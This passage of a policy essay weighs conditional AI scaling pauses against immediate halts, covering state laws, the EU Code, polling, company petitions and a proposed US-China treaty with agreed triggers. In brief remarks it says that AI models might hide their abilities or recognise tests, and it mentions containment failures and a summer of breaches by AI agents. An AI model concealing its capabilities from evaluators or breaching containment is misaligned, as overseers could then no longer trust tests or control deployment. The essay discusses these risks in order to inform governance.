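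Karnofsky thought Habryka was comparing a broad category with a narrow one. If direct regulation included everything from liability to audits, it was unfair to compare it with scaling policies alone. He suggested comparing laws based on scaling policies with measures openly meant to slow AI. He counted SB 53 and the EU Code as progress on such laws and found no progress on measures to slow AI. Comparing broader approaches, he again saw more progress on testing for dangers, adding safeguards and publishing the results than on regulating AI development directly. But he granted that someone more pessimistic about the risk might consider all of this progress worthless.

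The European rules count against Habryka. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 require a company to define tiers of capability and use them to decide whether it may proceed, which is close to the mechanism he said nobody had designed. The American laws support him more, because in California, New York and Illinois a test result obliges a developer to do only what its own framework requires. If we count only rules that could stop a company, conditional pauses have one partial success, in Europe, and direct limits have none.

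Habryka's claim that direct limits were never properly tried is harder to judge. Campaigners put less work into them, but that doesn't show that more work would have succeeded. SB 1047 is some evidence that it might have. Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill, with its liability rules, and it failed because the governor vetoed it. A majority of legislators were therefore willing to go further than SB 53 later did, in the state where most of the leading companies are based.

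Karnofsky offers a plausible explanation for why the milder law passed. He noticed that officials find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet, and that they care a great deal about not holding back the industry. SB 53 fits this explanation well. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. The law made that practice mandatory, much as Hubinger and Christiano had predicted in 2023.

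Legislators who copy industry practice will mostly pass rules that companies can follow without slowing down. For years they had no example of a company keeping a promise to pause at a capability threshold, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known such promise.

The pauses later that year could give lawmakers a new model. A law could require developers to stop the affected work after a serious containment failure and let an outside body decide when it was safe to resume. This rule would be much narrower than Hubinger wanted. But its trigger would be a failure that had already happened, so officials would not have to rely on a disputed test score.

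### Later verdicts on Hubinger's plan

Hubinger's plan depended on governments making the companies' pauses compulsory, and later judgments of it depended mainly on that step. The early-2025 reviewer thought Hubinger's title could fit only policies backed by regulation, and had become more pessimistic about getting them. About a year and a half after its first policy, even Anthropic had not set out its ASL-4 requirements, and the political climate made lasting regulation less likely. The reviewer still thought voluntary policies were useful, at least if companies were open about when they would proceed without reasonable safety.

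Another reader complained that the essay had blurred the difference between a rule that a government enforces and a promise that a company makes. This reader thought the world had got company promises but not really government rules, except perhaps in the EU Code.

By 2026 Hubinger himself considered binding rules of this kind extremely unlikely, and he explained that Anthropic's new policy relied on transparency instead. The American laws that followed fit this newer approach. New York and Illinois require developers to disclose and follow their plans, but let them decide whether those plans include a stop.

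His verdict weakens the political case he made in 2023, when he told people who wanted a full stop that their demand was not yet realistic. If a binding conditional pause is now extremely unlikely too, feasibility is a much weaker reason to prefer it to a full stop. The choice then depends more on which policy would work better if political will grew, and which campaign would do more to build that will.

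Defenders can reply that their campaign, though it fell short, left a system that a future legislature could build on. Companies have written frameworks, states collect incident reports, and Illinois will require auditors. Adding a duty to stop would take a legislature less time than building the whole system from nothing. This reply is strongest for a legislature that already wants to act. It is less useful for persuading one that does not, which is what Habryka thought campaigners should have been doing.

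### Polls, petitions and calls for a slower pace

Americans have told pollsters for years that they would accept slower progress in AI. In April 2023, YouGov told respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for a pause, then asked whether they supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent said they did. Mentioning the leaders probably raised that figure, and respondents could take "some kinds" to mean whichever kinds they disliked.

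In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. This is good evidence that people dislike a reckless race, but someone could give this answer and still oppose any pause.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions and people who never would. The result also doesn't show what respondents wanted developers to do about less capable systems in the meantime.

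These polls show that a pause would not obviously be unpopular. They don't show that a conditional pause would be more popular than an immediate one, because none of them asked people to choose between the two. A better poll would describe one policy to half the sample and the other to the rest, and would mention the likely drawbacks of each. It would also ask how much the issue affected people's votes, since politicians can safely ignore a majority that cares more about other things.

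The institute published the poll with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The ban would start now and end when these conditions were met, so it is neither a scaling policy nor a permanent stop. It would cover only superintelligence, and developers would disagree about how close to it they could go.

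In 2026 more people inside the companies began to ask for a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition that Jasmine Wang and other OpenAI researchers signed, appealed to the American government in July. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI.

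A slower pace differs from both kinds of pause. Like a halt, it would start immediately, without waiting for a dangerous test result. But companies would keep building more capable systems, so a pessimist would see it mainly as a way to gain time. It resembles the gradual limits Habryka wanted, except that he wanted governments to impose them. By November Altman was arguing for limits on capability as well. The heads of two leading companies had now publicly accepted that the pace might be too fast, sooner than defenders in 2023 had expected.

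President Donald Trump disagreed. In late September he promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

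Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called simply an AI dialogue. The two countries planned another exchange by November. The channel could help them avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but neither country agreed to limit what its companies train.

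Karnofsky can fairly cite the president's refusal as evidence that an immediate pause lacked political support. But the refusal also counts against a conditional pause, because a president who refuses to pause now has no obvious reason to promise to do so later. The accord shows that in 2026 the administration would accept a scaling policy's checks on companies, but not a point at which they must stop.

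### How much depends on what companies say

Pessimists also reply that the companies helped to create the political conditions they now describe as an obstacle. McInnis accused Amodei of making a pause sound hardly worth considering and then treating the lack of support for one as a fact about the world. On this view, a forecast that politicians will reject a pause is partly self-fulfilling, because politicians ask the leading companies whether a pause is possible.

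The example that companies set may also matter. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow on its own. One commenter compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat. Karnofsky thought the message was at least honest. He argued that companies were not going to take these measures by themselves, and that regulators were better off knowing they could not leave safety to the companies. Another commenter agreed with the point about regulators and wished Karnofsky had put it at the top of his post.

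Amodei's September essay is a partial test of this reply. He did much of what McInnis had asked for, and Altman joined him, but within the same month the president still refused to slow down. Support from company leaders was not enough to change federal policy quickly.

It is a weak test, though. Amodei asked for a managed pace rather than a pause, and both companies were still building larger models. Legislators had also heard for three years that stopping was unrealistic, and a few weeks of a different message would not necessarily undo that. The essay also followed a summer of breaches by AI agents, so it would be hard to tell whether the companies' statements or their models' behavior caused any later change in policy.

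A specific bill would provide more useful evidence. If Anthropic and OpenAI both lobbied for a law that could make them stop and it failed, defenders would have a stronger case that politics was the real obstacle. If it passed, the pessimists' reply would seem much stronger. In New York, it would help to know who asked for the ban on deploying dangerous models to be removed, and what the companies told legislators about it.

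### A treaty with agreed triggers

Some proposals try to combine the two positions. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues argued that governments should prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if those systems show worrying abilities. That November Otto Barten, director of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in *Time* magazine. Countries including at least the United States and China would agree to stop unsafe training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control.

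Such a treaty could work in four steps:

1. The countries agree on the evidence that would trigger a stop, and on who judges it.
2. They set up inspections and a record of where the large collections of AI chips are.
3. When the judges find that a trigger has been met, every member stops the training covered by the treaty.
4. Training resumes when the judges accept that the agreed safeguards are in place.

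This would answer several objections to company policies. A careful company would no longer have to stop while its rivals continued, so it would have less need for an escape clause. It would not judge its own tests, and could not drop the rule by publishing a new version of its policy. Countries could still withdraw, but they would have to do so openly. Sceptics could sign because they expected the trigger never to be met, as Karnofsky hoped they would with scaling policies.

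A conditional pause agreed between governments would not make the tests any better. Models might still hide their abilities or recognise that they were being tested, and inconclusive results could be even harder for governments to handle than for a single company. Anthropic could not tell for nine months whether its models posed a serious biological risk. Two rival governments would have to agree on such a question when the one ahead had a reason to deny that a trigger had been met and the one behind had a reason to insist that it had.

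The voting rule would therefore matter a great deal. Suppose each country has an institute with an 80 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous system and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one, and that their errors are independent. If both institutes must agree before training stops, they will catch 64 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly stop 1 per cent of safe ones. If either institute can order a stop, they will catch 96 per cent and wrongly stop 19 per cent. Pessimists would want the second rule, and governments worried about their rivals would probably insist on the first. In practice the institutes would share many blind spots, so a second institute would help less than in this example.

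The countries could avoid some of these arguments by using computing power as the trigger. Inspectors can check the size of a training run more easily than a model's abilities. But size is only loosely related to danger, and a fixed limit allows more capable models each year as methods improve. A limit low enough to leave a wide margin would take effect immediately, making the treaty much like MIRI's.

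A treaty with triggers also places demands on countries before a trigger is met. Hubinger expected companies to accept conditional rules because they would give up only income that might never come. But countries would need inspections and chip records from the first day, because they could not set them up in the few weeks after a dangerous result. People who thought the danger was remote would have to accept that intrusion now, and might refuse.

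For the same reason, supporters of a halt and of a conditional pause share a practical interest. Either agreement would require governments to know where the chips are and what developers are doing with them. The United States and China could begin exchanging that information before settling whether a stop should be immediate or conditional. A country that never agreed to either would still learn more about its rival's progress, which might make it less afraid to slow down or convince it that it was falling behind.
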